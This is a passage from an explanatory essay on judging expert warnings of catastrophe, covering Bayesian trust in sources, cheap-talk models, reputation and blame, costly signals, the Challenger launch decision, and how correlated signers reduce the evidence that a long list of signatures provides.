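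Much depends on a, the chance that an unreliable source would make the claim. Trust falls only when a is higher than the listener's prior probability for the claim. If unreliable sources issued this warning once in 100 cases instead of 50 times, the same 1,000 cases would contain about 15 warnings, 10 of them from reliable sources. Trust would rise from 50% to 67%, and belief in the hazard from 2% to 67%. These figures are too favorable to the experts, because they assume that reliable sources are perfectly reliable, which nobody is about catastrophes. But they illustrate why a listener needs to know how often unreliable sources issue such warnings.

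Erik Olsson's model allows for every degree of reliability, including sources that are wrong more often than right. Suppose the listener's estimate of a source's accuracy follows a beta distribution with parameters 3 and 2, which has an average of 60%. If the source makes a claim with a prior probability of 2%, the average falls to about 50%, and a second, unrelated claim with the same prior lowers it to 43%. The listener then treats whatever the source says as evidence for the opposite. This would be a strange way to treat scientists who have made two surprising claims, though it may be sensible with a habitual liar.

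People do revise their trust in roughly this way. In *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (2018), Collins, Hahn and colleagues report experiments in which participants read claims such as that valium is one of the best remedies for a severe cough. Some were told that the speaker was a clinical nurse specialist, others that he was a drug addict. Participants changed their belief in the claim depending on the source, and also changed their opinion of the source depending on how expected the claim was. A study by Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch also supports the Bovens and Hartmann model.

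A single measure of reliability doesn't distinguish ignorance from bias. A politician who defends a string of failed policies looks unreliable, yet everyone can predict that he will praise his party's next success, and that praise will be correct. *The Bias‐and‐Expertise Model* (Young and de‐Wit, 2025) therefore tracks expertise and bias separately. In this model, a source is more persuasive when it speaks against its own bias.

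A deeper problem is that the listener is testing the speaker against the listener's own opinion. Doctors can trust a pregnancy test because someone has compared its results with actual pregnancies. The listener has no such check, so one who wrongly puts the probability of a real hazard at 2% will distrust the experts who are right about it. Merdes and colleagues conclude that neither model solves this. It seems wise for listeners to let an implausible warning lower their trust only a little unless they have good grounds for their own estimate.

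### Builders and forecasters

Many people who warn about a technology are the ones who build it, and they know a great deal about it. An engineer in 1900 could work out a car's top speed and braking distance. But the number of people who would die on the roads also depended on how many would buy cars, where they would drive and what laws governments would pass, and knowing about engines didn't help much in predicting those things. Builders also get little practice at predicting a technology's effects on society, because those may take decades to appear, while they find out quickly whether a machine works.

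The word "expert" obscures this difference. *Whom to trust*, a study of how people infer credibility, gives the example of technology entrepreneurs who discuss international politics. *What Do Experts Know* examines how laypeople can tell whether an expert is passing on knowledge or only an opinion, and considers disagreement among experts as one clue. Lund and Iyer recommend judging experts by how they have performed in similar cases, rather than by their prestige, confidence or years of study. For builders who forecast social effects, the relevant record is the accuracy of their past forecasts of such effects, if anyone has scored them.

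Still, a builder with no skill at forecasting society can rightly change a listener's mind. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that a machine will ever be capable of doing great harm, and a 20% chance that safeguards would then fail. That makes the risk 2%. If builders persuade the listener that the capability is 90% likely, the risk becomes 18%, even though they have said nothing about safeguards. But they have to specify that the capability is what they know about. If they say only that the machine could cause a catastrophe, the listener can't tell whether they are speaking about the capability, where they are experts, or about the safeguards, where they may be guessing.

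Builders can reasonably reply that they know more than they can say. Some of their knowledge is tacit, as when an experienced mechanic may hear that an engine is about to fail but be unable to explain how. Some of it is confidential, such as unpublished test results or a weakness that an attacker could use. Goldman's account allows for this, since a listener who doesn't know the expert's reasons can still have reasons to think they are good.

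An expert's claim to have a feel for the technology or confidential evidence deserves some weight, but any speaker can make it, including one who has neither. Listeners can test such claims. A mechanic who says he can hear what is wrong with a car shows it when he names the faulty part and the car runs again. Similarly, builders with a real feel for their technology should be better than outsiders at predicting what the next version will do. They can also show confidential evidence to an outsider who promises secrecy and then reports whether it supports the warning.

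It also helps to find out whether the speaker has undisclosed reasons for the warning. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes Matilda, an oncologist who tells a patient that he has pancreatic cancer. She hasn't seen the scans and is repeating what a very competent colleague told her in a hurry. She may well know that the diagnosis is true, but she can't answer the patient's questions, and Lackey argues that an expert in that position shouldn't flatly assert it. Someone who signs a warning because better-informed colleagues are worried is in the same position, whereas an insider with secret data could answer questions in private.

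### Should an expert's word replace your own reasons?

Linda Zagzebski argues that a listener who finds someone clearly better placed to know should adopt that person's belief. In her view, the authority's word replaces the listener's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. She compares this to stopping at a red light, when you still know that you are in a hurry but don't weigh that against the law.

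She draws on an argument by the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. Suppose an authority gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, you get 70 right, and your mistakes are unrelated to the authority's. You will disagree on about 34 questions, and the authority will be right on about 27 of those. If you stick to your own answer when you disagree, with nothing else to go on, you will probably be wrong.

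Lackey replies that you would score just as well by treating the authority's word as very strong evidence that normally outweighs your own evidence. You could do better by making an exception whenever you know the authority is wrong. Zagzebski allows that a doctor who prescribes 4,000 pills an hour has lost her authority on the matter. But Lackey says that noticing this is absurd requires comparing it with other things you know, which replacement was supposed to rule out. Replacement also gives no guidance when two authorities disagree. Lackey would treat experts as advisers, much as jurors treat expert witnesses, and expect them to explain themselves.

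Others take positions in between. Dormandy (2017), in *Epistemic Authority*, argues that someone who has good reasons for a belief but doesn't use them is no longer justified in holding it, so the belief should rest on both the authority and those reasons. *To Preempt or Not to Preempt* rejects both the policy of always adding an authority's view to one's own reasons and the policy of always replacing those reasons with it. Hexsel defends a narrower version of replacement, under which people can rationally disagree with an authority only in a limited range of cases.

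Lackey's position seems stronger than Raz's. Raz's arithmetic is a strong reason to defer to an astronomer about eclipses, but it works only if the listener knows the authority's success rate, and nobody knows that rate for a general warning of catastrophe. More basically, a listener who wanted to replace their own estimate of 2% with the experts' belief would need to know what the experts believe, and "could" might mean 2% or 56%. The listener can therefore only weigh the warning as evidence.

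### When the reasons make the speaker redundant

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about reasoning and AI risk, argues that a speaker's authority matters less the more of their argument you have. In his example, a famous geologist and a teenage delinquent each make a surprising claim about rocks. You would believe the geologist and doubt the teenager. But if both then present full technical cases that are equally good, their references check out, and you can follow the arguments, the geologist's fame should count for very little.

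The reason is that the truth affects what experts believe only by way of the evidence. Yudkowsky compares this to a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night and makes the pavement slippery 90% of the time it is on. If you know only that it is night, the chance of a slippery pavement is 9%. If you know that the sprinkler is on, the chance is 90%, and learning that it is also night changes nothing. In the same way:

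P(claim, given the argument and the expert's belief) = P(claim, given the argument)

This holds only if you have all of the expert's evidence and can judge it as well as the expert can. Yudkowsky accepts that this never quite happens. A leading expert is more likely than you to know of counter-evidence that the argument leaves out, and may judge a step by an intuition that took thirty years to develop. A layperson who checks three papers on climate change has seen a tiny part of the evidence, and would do better to work out whom to trust. An argument written for the public may also differ from the one that convinced the expert.

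*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026), a paper on how AI systems should treat their sources, makes a similar distinction. A speaker's identity adds no evidence when you can inspect their argument, but it is evidence when you have to rely on their word. A one-sentence warning gives no argument to inspect, so its weight depends entirely on who the speakers are.

How much of a document a reader has to take on trust depends on what the reader already knows. An immunologist who reads the long report on mirror bacteria can judge its claims about immune defences without relying on who wrote them, but may have to trust the authors about soil. A newspaper reader has to trust them on nearly all of it. Even so, the report gives that reader more to go on than a headline would, because immunologists have begun to dispute particular steps in its argument in public, and a reader who isn't a biologist can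 still notice whether the authors have an answer.

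## Judging whether the speaker would have warned anyway

An expert who can tell whether a hazard is real may still warn about it when it isn't, out of habit, self-interest or caution. Suppose the honest experts in a field warn in 80% of cases where there is a hazard and 10% of cases where there is none. Their warnings have a likelihood ratio of 8. Now suppose half of the field's speakers would warn 60% of the time whether or not there is a hazard, and listeners can't tell the two groups apart. The chance of hearing a warning is then 70% if there is a hazard (the average of 80% and 60%) and 35% if there isn't (the average of 10% and 60%), so the ratio falls to 2. A listener who initially thought the hazard had a 2% chance of being real would raise that to about 4% after a warning, compared with about 14% if the warning were known to come from an honest expert.

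Even if only one speaker in ten warned regardless, the ratio would fall to 5.2. It therefore helps to know which group a speaker belongs to, and a good first check is whether they have ever looked into a possible danger and declared it harmless.

### Why cheap talk is vague

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and nobody can verify it. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much an expert can convey this way to a listener whose goals differ slightly from the expert's. Wolitzky (2024) sets out a simple version of their model in *Lecture 4* of an MIT course.

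An expert knows how dangerous something is on a scale from 0 to 100, where every level is equally likely. The listener hears the expert's message and chooses a level of precaution. The listener wants that level to equal the danger, while the expert wants it to be 10 points higher than the danger, and the listener knows this. Each loses the square of the distance between the chosen level and the one they wanted.

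Exact numbers can't work here, because if the listener took them at face value, an expert who knew the danger was 40 would say 50. The listener would expect this and subtract 10, so the expert would say 60, and so on until the numbers carried no information.

Two broad categories can keep an expert truthful even if the expert would like to exaggerate a little, because the only exaggeration available is a large one. Let "low" mean 0 to 30 and "high" mean 30 to 100. The listener responds with the middle of the range, which is 15 for "low" and 65 for "high". An expert who knows that the danger is 20 would like a precaution of 30. Saying "low" gets 15 and saying "high" gets 65, which is much further off, so the expert tells the truth. The boundary has to be at 30 because an expert who knows that the danger is exactly 30 would like a precaution of 40, which is 25 points from either response.

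The same condition applies at every boundary when there are more categories, and it makes each category wider than the one below it:

width of the next category = width of this category + 4 × bias

The bias is how much more precaution the expert wants than the listener does. Since the widths have to add up to 100, a larger bias leaves room for fewer categories:

| Bias | Most categories possible | Ranges |
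|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 5 | 0–4, 4–16, 16–36, 36–64, 64–100 |
| 5 points | 3 | 0–13, 13–47, 47–100 |
| 10 points | 2 | 0–30, 30–100 |
| 25 points or more | 1 | 0–100 |

In the last row, the expert can't convey any information to the listener. That can also happen with a smaller bias. If listeners ignore an expert, the expert has no reason to choose words carefully, so the listeners are right to ignore what the expert says. Economists call this babbling.

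An expert who leans towards alarm can be precise about small dangers but only vague about large ones. With a bias of 2 points, the mildest message covers 4 points of the scale and the gravest covers 36. If the expert leans towards reassurance instead, the gravest message is the most precise.

In this version of the model, the expert is vague because the listener has no reason to believe a precise claim, not in order to deceive. Both would do better if the expert could convey the exact level. A listener can't infer bias from vagueness alone, because experts who know very little are vague too.

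A biased expert can be more credible by saying something that others can check. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models in which information is verifiable, so people can withhold it but can't lie about it. An engineer who says where water is seeping through a dam is closer to the verifiable case than one who says that dams are dangerous.

Comparisons can also be informative. Wolitzky gives the example of a seller with two goods who wants to make a sale but doesn't care which one the buyer takes. The seller has no reason to lie about which is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a scientist who always wants the public to worry more may have nothing to gain by misstating which of two technologies is worse. The scientist's claim that one technology is more dangerous than the other would then deserve more belief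 than a claim that either is dangerous, unless the scientist's funding depends on one of the two.

A listener who can choose whom to consult may have to accept more bias to get better information. Migrow, Park and Squintani (2025), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, study a leader with one loyal adviser and another who is better informed but more biased. As the informed adviser's bias grows, the leader may first have to stop consulting the loyal one to keep the informed one truthful. If the bias grows further, the leader does better to replace the informed adviser.

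### Reputation and lopsided blame

Experts also care what people will think of them later. Those who want to look well informed have a reason to say what their audience already believes, because audiences trust people who agree with them. Those who are unsure may follow their colleagues, since being wrong with others hurts a career less than being wrong alone. The economist Stephen Morris described an honest adviser who, for fear of seeming prejudiced, withholds true advice when a prejudiced adviser would say the same thing. If chemists regard people who call for bans as cranks, a level-headed chemist may keep quiet about a real danger.

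Experts may give or withhold a warning to protect their reputations, so a listener needs to know whether alarm or complacency is embarrassing in their field. A warning from a field where alarm is embarrassing is stronger evidence than one from a field where complacency is.

Blame can have a similar effect. People may forgive a false alarm within a month but remember a missed disaster for decades. Let p be the probability that the expert gives to the disaster. An expert who wants to minimise blame warns when:

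p × blame for a missed disaster > (1 − p) × blame for a false alarm

If an expert would be blamed equally for missing a disaster and for raising a false alarm, the expert warns whenever the probability of disaster is above 50%. If missing a disaster would bring 99 times as much blame, the expert warns whenever it is above 1%. The second expert may be sincere, and this may be the right policy, since a flood does far more harm than a needless evacuation. But listeners who take the warning to mean that a disaster is likely have misunderstood it. They could find out what it means by asking how probable a disaster would have to be before the expert would warn of it.

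General warnings lower this threshold further. If a warning names no date, nobody can ever show that it was a false alarm, so the expert risks little blame by giving it. Experts who kept quiet about a risk of human extinction would also escape blame if it happened, because nobody would be left to blame them.

### Advice that goes against the speaker's leaning

Suppose a minister is 85% sure that a new reactor is safe. A neutral adviser approves 80% of safe reactors and 20% of unsafe ones, while an enthusiast approves 95% and 60%.

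| The adviser's response | Minister's confidence after asking the neutral adviser | Minister's confidence after asking the enthusiast |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | 96% | 90% |
| Objects | 59% | 41% |

The enthusiast's approval means little, but enthusiasts hardly ever object to a safe reactor, so the enthusiast's objection is the only response that brings the minister's confidence below one half. The political scientist Randall Calvert showed in 1985 that, under certain conditions, a rational decision maker should prefer advisers with the same leaning. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, applies Calvert's argument to foreign policy, where an unexpected objection from a biased adviser can alert a leader to harm in a way that a neutral adviser's objection can't.

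Newspaper readers seem to give less weight to an endorsement they would have expected anyway. In *Media Bias and Influence*, Knight and Chiang (2008) compared readers' voting intentions before and after their paper endorsed a candidate, using daily surveys from the 2000 and 2004 American presidential campaigns with about 32,000 respondents. They also estimated how likely each paper was to endorse the Democrat, based on its owner and readers. They put the likelihood for the New York Times in 2000 at 90%, and estimated that its endorsement of Al Gore won over less than 1% of its readers. The most surprising endorsements among the large papers, by the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times, won over about 3%.

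The percentages for individual newspapers come from a fitted model, and the result was weaker when Knight and Chiang allowed opinion to drift differently among each newspaper's readers. The study also measures only how far endorsements persuaded readers, so it can't show that the surprising ones were better judgments.

### When people disagree about the speaker's interest

To make this allowance, a listener has to know whether the speaker is inclined to warn or to stay quiet, and people often disagree about this. A manufacturer that warns about its own product may lose sales. But the warning may also attract attention and investment by making the product seem powerful, or lead to rules that the manufacturer can afford to follow and smaller competitors can't. People who dismiss AI companies' warnings as marketing have such benefits in mind.

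Suppose one listener thinks warnings hurt the manufacturer's business, so it would warn 40% of the time if there were a hazard and 4% of the time if there weren't. For this listener the likelihood ratio is 10. A second listener thinks warnings help the business and puts the chances at 60% and 50%, a ratio of 1.2. A third finds both accounts equally plausible and so has to average the chances, which gives 50% and 27%, a ratio of only 1.9. Even a 50% chance that warnings help the business therefore removes most of the warning's value as evidence.

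A warning may even make listeners who are suspicious of the speaker less worried. *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters* (Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce, 2013) describes situations in which rational voters think better of a candidate after hearing something bad about them. Two reasonable people can therefore disagree more after hearing the same warning.

It helps to ask what the speaker is calling for and who would lose by it. Some of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria had long hoped to create them, and the ban they proposed would stop them from doing so. The warning also brought them a good deal of attention, but this probably wasn't worth more to them than the research. A company that calls for rules on its whole industry is harder to judge, because the rules might hurt its rivals more than they hurt it, and its employees may have different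 interests from its owners.

### Costly signals

Speakers can make a warning more credible by doing something that wouldn't be worth doing for most people who didn't believe it. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea that comes from Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market. Suppose employers would pay able workers 200 and others 100, but can't tell them apart. Getting a degree that teaches nothing useful takes effort equivalent to 50 in pay for an able student and 150 for anyone else. Since the degree raises pay by 100, it is worth the effort only for able students, so employers can rely on it as a sign of ability.

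A degree signals ability because it is harder to earn for people who lack that ability. A sacrifice supports a warning in the same way if it wouldn't be worth making for someone who didn't believe the warning. Giving up a well-paid job, as some AI researchers did in 2026, may meet this condition, though less clearly if they had another job lined up.

In the example at the start of this section, a listener who became certain that the speaker was an honest expert could raise the ratio from 2 to 8. But the 8 depends on how well honest experts can tell real hazards from imaginary ones, and a sacrifice is not evidence of that ability. A large sacrifice may also show that the speaker is unusually sure, but this strengthens the warning only if the speaker's surest beliefs are true more often than their other beliefs.

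Harold Camping, a Christian broadcaster in California, announced that Judgment Day would come on 21 May 2011. In the two weeks before that date, Augenblick, Cunha and colleagues (2012, *The Economics of Faith*) offered 23 followers of his station, Family Radio, a choice between $5 at once and a larger sum in four weeks. All but one preferred the $5 to any later sum up to $500, and the other would wait for $200. Among 29 Seventh-day Adventists, who also expect a Judgment Day but set no date, the median person would wait for $7. The researchers calculate that a typical follower of Camping was at least 98.6% sure of the prophecy.

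The sample was small, but the choices were private, so the followers weren't trying to impress each other. The Adventists' answers also make it unlikely that the followers had misunderstood the offer or distrusted the researchers. They sincerely believed a prediction that turned out to be false. KUNC's *Doomsday Believers Cope With an Intact World* (2011) reports that Camping said afterwards he was "flabbergasted", and that his organisation had already announced a date in 1994.

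### The night before the Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the space shuttle's booster rockets, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident later took testimony from the people involved.

The engineers were worried about the O-rings, rubber rings that kept hot gas from escaping through the booster joints. The forecast for the launch was about 26°F (−3°C). The coldest O-rings on any earlier flight had been at 53°F (12°C), in January 1985, and gas had leaked past some of them. Roger Boisjoly had examined those joints and found jet-black grease between the rings, along arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. He explained that cold rubber is harder, so the rings might seal the joint too late. Thiokol recommended against launching with O-rings colder than 53°F.

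This warning included a mechanism, a condition and a date, but no probability. When someone on the conference call asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't. He and a colleague had been trying since October to get better data on how the rubber behaved.

The managers had several reasons to discount what he said. Gas had also got past a seal on a flight at 75°F (24°C), so temperature might not be the cause. In tests, O-rings had still sealed after technicians cut large pieces out of them, and each joint had a second ring in case the first failed. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project for NASA, objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule the night before a flight, after 24 successful launches without it. Witnesses remembered him asking "when do you want me to launch, next April?", though he said the quotation was out of context. His colleague George Hardy said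 he was appalled by the recommendation but wouldn't launch against Thiokol's advice.

These objections had some force against the figure of 53°F, which was only the lowest temperature anyone had tried. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's representative at the launch site, said he could see why NASA questioned it, but not how NASA could accept a launch below 40°F, which he understood to be the lowest temperature the motor was supposed to withstand. While Mulloy was thinking of the consequences of a delay, McDonald was thinking of the blame for an accident. He told the NASA officials that if something went wrong, he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the decision to a board of inquiry.

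Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to talk in private and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager in the room, then asked Robert Lund, the head of engineering, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol told NASA to go ahead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff the next morning, killing all seven people on board.

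Thiokol's advice not to launch deserved much more weight than its later advice to launch. NASA was a major customer, so advising against a launch went against Thiokol's commercial interest. Lund also testified that in all their earlier dealings Thiokol had had to defend its readiness to fly. Thiokol reversed its advice after NASA had made its displeasure clear, and the commission concluded that the managers had changed their position "to accommodate a major customer". They would probably have advised launching whether or not the seals were safe, so this advice was hardly evidence of safety, but NASA acted as if it cancelled the first recommendation.

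Lund also said that he and his colleagues had ended up trying to prove that the motor would fail, although NASA normally expected them to prove that it would work. No honest engineer could have proved that it would fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, pointed out that five of the seals held, so a proof that all of them would fail would have been wrong.

The engineers took a moderate risk by speaking up. They were contradicting both their own managers and an important customer, but none of them staked his job on it that night, and Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to decide. But the Online Ethics Center records that he had written to Lund about the danger the previous summer, so his concern predated the forecast. He clearly meant what he said, as did Camping's followers. His warning was better evidence than theirs because other engineers could examine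 the blackened grease for themselves.

Little of this reached the people in charge of the launch. At about five in the morning, Mulloy and a colleague told William Lucas, the director of their NASA centre, that some people at Thiokol had been worried about the cold but that the matter was settled. Lucas testified that he would have objected if he had known that nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the flight. Four other senior officials, including the launch director, told the commission that they had not heard about Thiokol's objections.

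## Counting the independent judgments behind a list of signatures

William Lucas thought that knowing nearly all of Thiokol's engineers opposed the Challenger launch would have mattered. People who collect hundreds of signatures for a warning also assume that the number of experts matters. How much more evidence a group of experts provides than one expert depends on how many of them judged the question for themselves.

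### Followers who add nothing

Goldman includes agreement among experts in his list of things a novice can check, but he warns against just counting how many experts agree. He imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Anyone who knows what the guru thinks also knows what every follower thinks, so there is no point in asking them. Likewise, a fourth person repeating a rumour doesn't make it more credible if all four heard it from the same source.

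This follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose a leading expert has given a warning and a colleague then agrees. The listener should multiply the odds by a further ratio:

ratio added by the colleague = P(colleague agrees, given the leader's warning and a real hazard) / P(colleague agrees, given the leader's warning and no hazard)

A devoted follower is certain to agree whether or not the hazard is real, so the ratio is 1. It is also 1 for a follower who agrees 80% of the time in both cases. If the colleague would agree 80% of the time when the hazard is real and 40% of the time when it isn't, the ratio is 2.

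Goldman describes two ways a colleague can achieve a ratio above 1. One is to reach the conclusion separately, for example by running a different experiment. The other is to start from the leader's reasons, look for objections the leader missed, and find that the objections fail. Experts who have read each other's work can therefore still add evidence.

A small group's opinion can also carry more weight than a large group's. Goldman says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, a novice who knew how both groups form their beliefs wouldn't have to side with the creationists. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their leaders' opinions than evolutionary scientists do.

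### Good judges of experts

The philosopher David Coady rejects Goldman's principle and, in *When experts disagree* (2007), offers a qualified defence of going by the number of experts on each side. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, explain his reasoning with the example of a weather forecaster. The people who trust her may be bad at forecasting but good at judging forecasters. If they know her record and a newcomer doesn't, their trust gives the newcomer a reason to believe her.

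Jennifer Lackey thinks an expert's agreement adds evidence even if the expert took the belief entirely from a colleague, provided the expert has checked that the colleague is reliable, watched for contrary evidence and compared the claim with what they already know. Someone who merely parrots the colleague adds nothing, but in her view that person isn't forming beliefs rationally.

In *Belief Dependence*, the philosopher Zach Barnett defends the more usual view that fully dependent opinions add nothing. His test is whether a listener could have predicted the agreement. Suppose Beth gets 90 out of 100 yes-or-no questions right, and Chad answers the same questions. If he copies her answers blindly, an answer they share is still 90% likely to be right. If he copies them but corrects half of her mistakes, they agree on 95 questions and are right on 90 of those, or about 95%. If he works alone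 and is as accurate as Beth, an answer they share is about 99% likely to be right.

Barnett can also explain Coady's example of the forecaster. The newcomer benefits from learning that sensible people consider the forecaster reliable. Someone who already knew this would learn nothing more from hearing them repeat her forecast for tomorrow.

Experts' judgments can be dependent even if the experts have never met. Barnett imagines millions of people who tell the sex of a chicken from the way it struts, a method that is right 90% of the time and that nobody ever misapplies. Even if they all discovered the method separately, their unanimous verdict is only 90% likely to be right, because anyone who knew one person's answer could predict the rest.

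His test seems the most useful for warnings because it covers both copying and shared methods. If a thousand people sign because they admire the same prizewinner, they have probably all judged him by the same prize. The agreement of the scientists who warned about mirror bacteria was harder to predict, because most of them began as sceptics.

### The effective number of opinions

Most groups of experts are neither clones nor strangers. Suppose n experts each estimate the same quantity. If their errors are independent, averaging the estimates divides the expected squared error by n. If the errors of every pair have a correlation of r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 that they are identical, averaging divides it only by:

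effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

For 350 signers with a correlation of 0.3, the effective number of independent judgments is 350 / (1 + 349 × 0.3) = 350 / 105.7, or about 3.3. Their average is only as accurate as the average of three or four independent experts.

| Number of experts | Effective number at r = 0.1 | At r = 0.3 | At r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
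| 50 | 8.5 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 350 | 9.7 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 15,364 | 10.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 |

However many people sign, the effective number of independent judgments can't exceed 1/r, where r is the correlation between signers' judgments. If r is 0.3, another 350 signatures would raise the effective number by about 0.01. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, called such upper bounds "remarkably low". *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) gives the same limit for experts who state probabilities.

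How far a warning should move a listener depends heavily on whether the experts behind it judged independently. Suppose one expert's warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If 350 experts were independent, the listener would raise 1.5 to the power of 350, which gives a 62-digit number and would make almost any hazard virtually certain. In the simplest statistical model, correlated experts who all agree have a combined ratio of 1.5 to the power of their effective number. With 3.3 effective opinions, the combined ratio is about 3.8, which raises a prior of 2% to about 7%.

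The formula assumes that the experts give numerical estimates, that they are equally accurate, and that every pair is equally correlated. It also leaves out any bias they all share. If everyone overestimates a risk by ten percentage points, so does the average, no matter how many people contribute. *When Is a Crowd Wise?* (Davis-Stober, 2014) examines bias and dependence together, and calls a crowd wise if combining its judgments gives a smaller expected squared error than picking a member at random. This standard is low enough that a crowd of 350 could meet it while being worth only three or four independent opinions.

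Real experts tend to form clusters. If the 350 signers belonged to five schools of thought with 70 members each, and their errors had a correlation of 0.9 within a school and none between schools, the effective number of independent opinions would be about 5.5. Doubling the size of every school would hardly change that number, but adding one expert from outside all five would raise it by one if the listener gave that expert's estimate enough weight.

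Nobody has measured the correlation among people who sign warnings of catastrophe, so 0.3 is only an illustration. A very cautious listener might plan for the worst possible correlation. De Oliveira, Ishii and Lin (2023), in *Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information*, show that with two possible states of the world and two possible actions, such a listener can get the best guaranteed result by using a single source and ignoring the others. Assuming the worst correlation is too pessimistic for most purposes, but the result suggests that studying one good expert's reasons can be a better use of time than counting names.

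### When unanimous agreement is a bad sign

Signing a warning is more like answering yes than giving an estimate, and correlation between signers' judgments makes it much more likely that they all say yes wrongly. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) reports simulations of 14 advisers who are each right 70% of the time. If they were independent, they would all be wrong on about one in 20 million questions. With a correlation of 0.2 in the underlying model, they were all wrong on about one in 2,000, and with a correlation of 0.5, about one in 66.

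Unanimous agreement can also be evidence that something has gone wrong. Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, consider witnesses who try to pick out a criminal from a police line-up. Based on experiments with staged crimes, they assume that a witness picks a guilty suspect 52% of the time and an innocent one about 13% of the time. But occasionally the police run a biased line-up, perhaps because only the suspect fits the description. Then each witness has a 90% chance of picking the suspect, guilty or not. If half of all suspects are guilty, their model gives these probabilities of guilt:

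| Witnesses, all of whom pick the suspect | If 1 line-up in 10,000 is biased | If 1 line-up in 100 is biased |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 79% |
| 3 | 98.3% | 94% |
| 5 | 99.7% | 88% |
| 10 | 97.7% | 59% |
| 23 | 51% | 50% |

Honest witnesses make mistakes, so a long run of agreement is unlikely in a fair line-up even if the suspect is guilty. As more witnesses agree, bias eventually becomes the better explanation for their agreement. If one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in the suspect's guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three. If one in 100 is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can raise the probability of guilt to 95%.

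Gunn and colleagues connect this to an ancient Jewish rule that the Sanhedrin, a court with 23 judges for most capital cases, had to acquit a defendant whom every judge found guilty. The model fits the judges only loosely because they talked to each other.

In the table, confidence falls towards the 50% the court started with, but never below it. So in this model a unanimous warning can be worthless, but it is never evidence of safety. The result also depends on an error that affects everyone at once and is equally likely whether or not the suspect is guilty.

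In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, Dellsén applies similar reasoning to scientists. In his example, a layperson knows that most of 100 experts accept a theory, and thinks there is a 1% chance that nearly all the others have simply followed the majority. Under his assumptions, the theory gets the most support when 95 experts accept it. Acceptance by all 100 supports it only about as much as acceptance by 86. He excludes questions on which experts could hardly be wrong, such as whether the earth is round.

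Dissent can therefore make the majority more credible, but a list of signatures leaves it out because people who disagree don't sign. A listener needs other evidence to tell whether the field is unanimous, divided or mostly opposed.

### Who was invited and who declined

Suppose a field has 10,000 experts, and 4% of them are anxious enough to sign a warning about their technology even if there is no hazard. Organisers who know whom to ask can then collect 350 signatures from these 400 people whether or not the hazard is real, so the list is hardly evidence of one. If they had invited 400 experts at random and 350 had signed, it would be strong evidence that most of the field was worried.

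A listener needs to know how many experts there are, how many the organisers invited to sign and how they chose them. Even surveys can give different results depending on whom the researchers ask. It also helps to know why some people didn't sign. They may think the warning is false or too weak, dislike public campaigns, or have never opened the email.

Experts who disagree about the hazard can sign the same broadly worded warning. For example, 300 experts might sign a statement that a new technology could be catastrophic, with 100 fearing an accident, 100 fearing terrorists, and 100 fearing that the technology will give one government too much power. If each group dismisses the other two groups' fears, 200 of the 300 signers reject each hazard. The statement may still be right, because only one group has to be right, but each hazard has the support of only 100 experts.

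### The World Scientists' Warnings of 1992 and 2017

In 1992 the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, published the "World Scientists' Warning to Humanity", which said that people were on a collision course with the natural world. The physicist Henry Kendall coordinated it. A copy of the text gives the number of signers as 1,575, including 99 of the 196 living Nobel laureates, though later accounts put the total above 1,700. Twenty-five years later, eight scientists published a sequel, *World Scientists' Warning to Humanity* (Ripple, Wolf and colleagues, 2017), with 15,364 further signers from 184 countries.

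Both warnings are more specific than a single sentence about extinction, but they leave their gravest claims open:

| Warning | What it specified | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | Up to a third of species may disappear by 2100; most tropical rainforest will be gone by then at current rates; one or a few decades remain to avert the threats | How likely the losses are; which biological systems might collapse; how many people the "vast human misery" would affect |
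| 2017 | Changes since 1992 in nine areas, such as a 62% rise in carbon dioxide emissions, a 75% rise in the number of ocean dead zones and a 68% fall in emissions of ozone-depleting gases | When it will be "too late" to change course; how likely widespread misery is and how many people it would affect |

The figures in the 2017 article mostly describe what had already happened. Readers can check them in the datasets that Ripple and colleagues cite, so the signatures add little evidence. The signatures matter more for the claim that misery will follow, which is harder to check, but fewer of the signers were qualified to judge it.

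In the invitation that appears in Transcend's *World Scientists’ Warning to Humanity*, the organisers asked more scientists to sign, from any discipline, such as medicine or economics. They said that the article could be read in six minutes and that endorsing it meant signatories "generally agree". An economist could therefore sign because of the passage on inequality while doubting the one on fisheries, and the list would not show that doubt.

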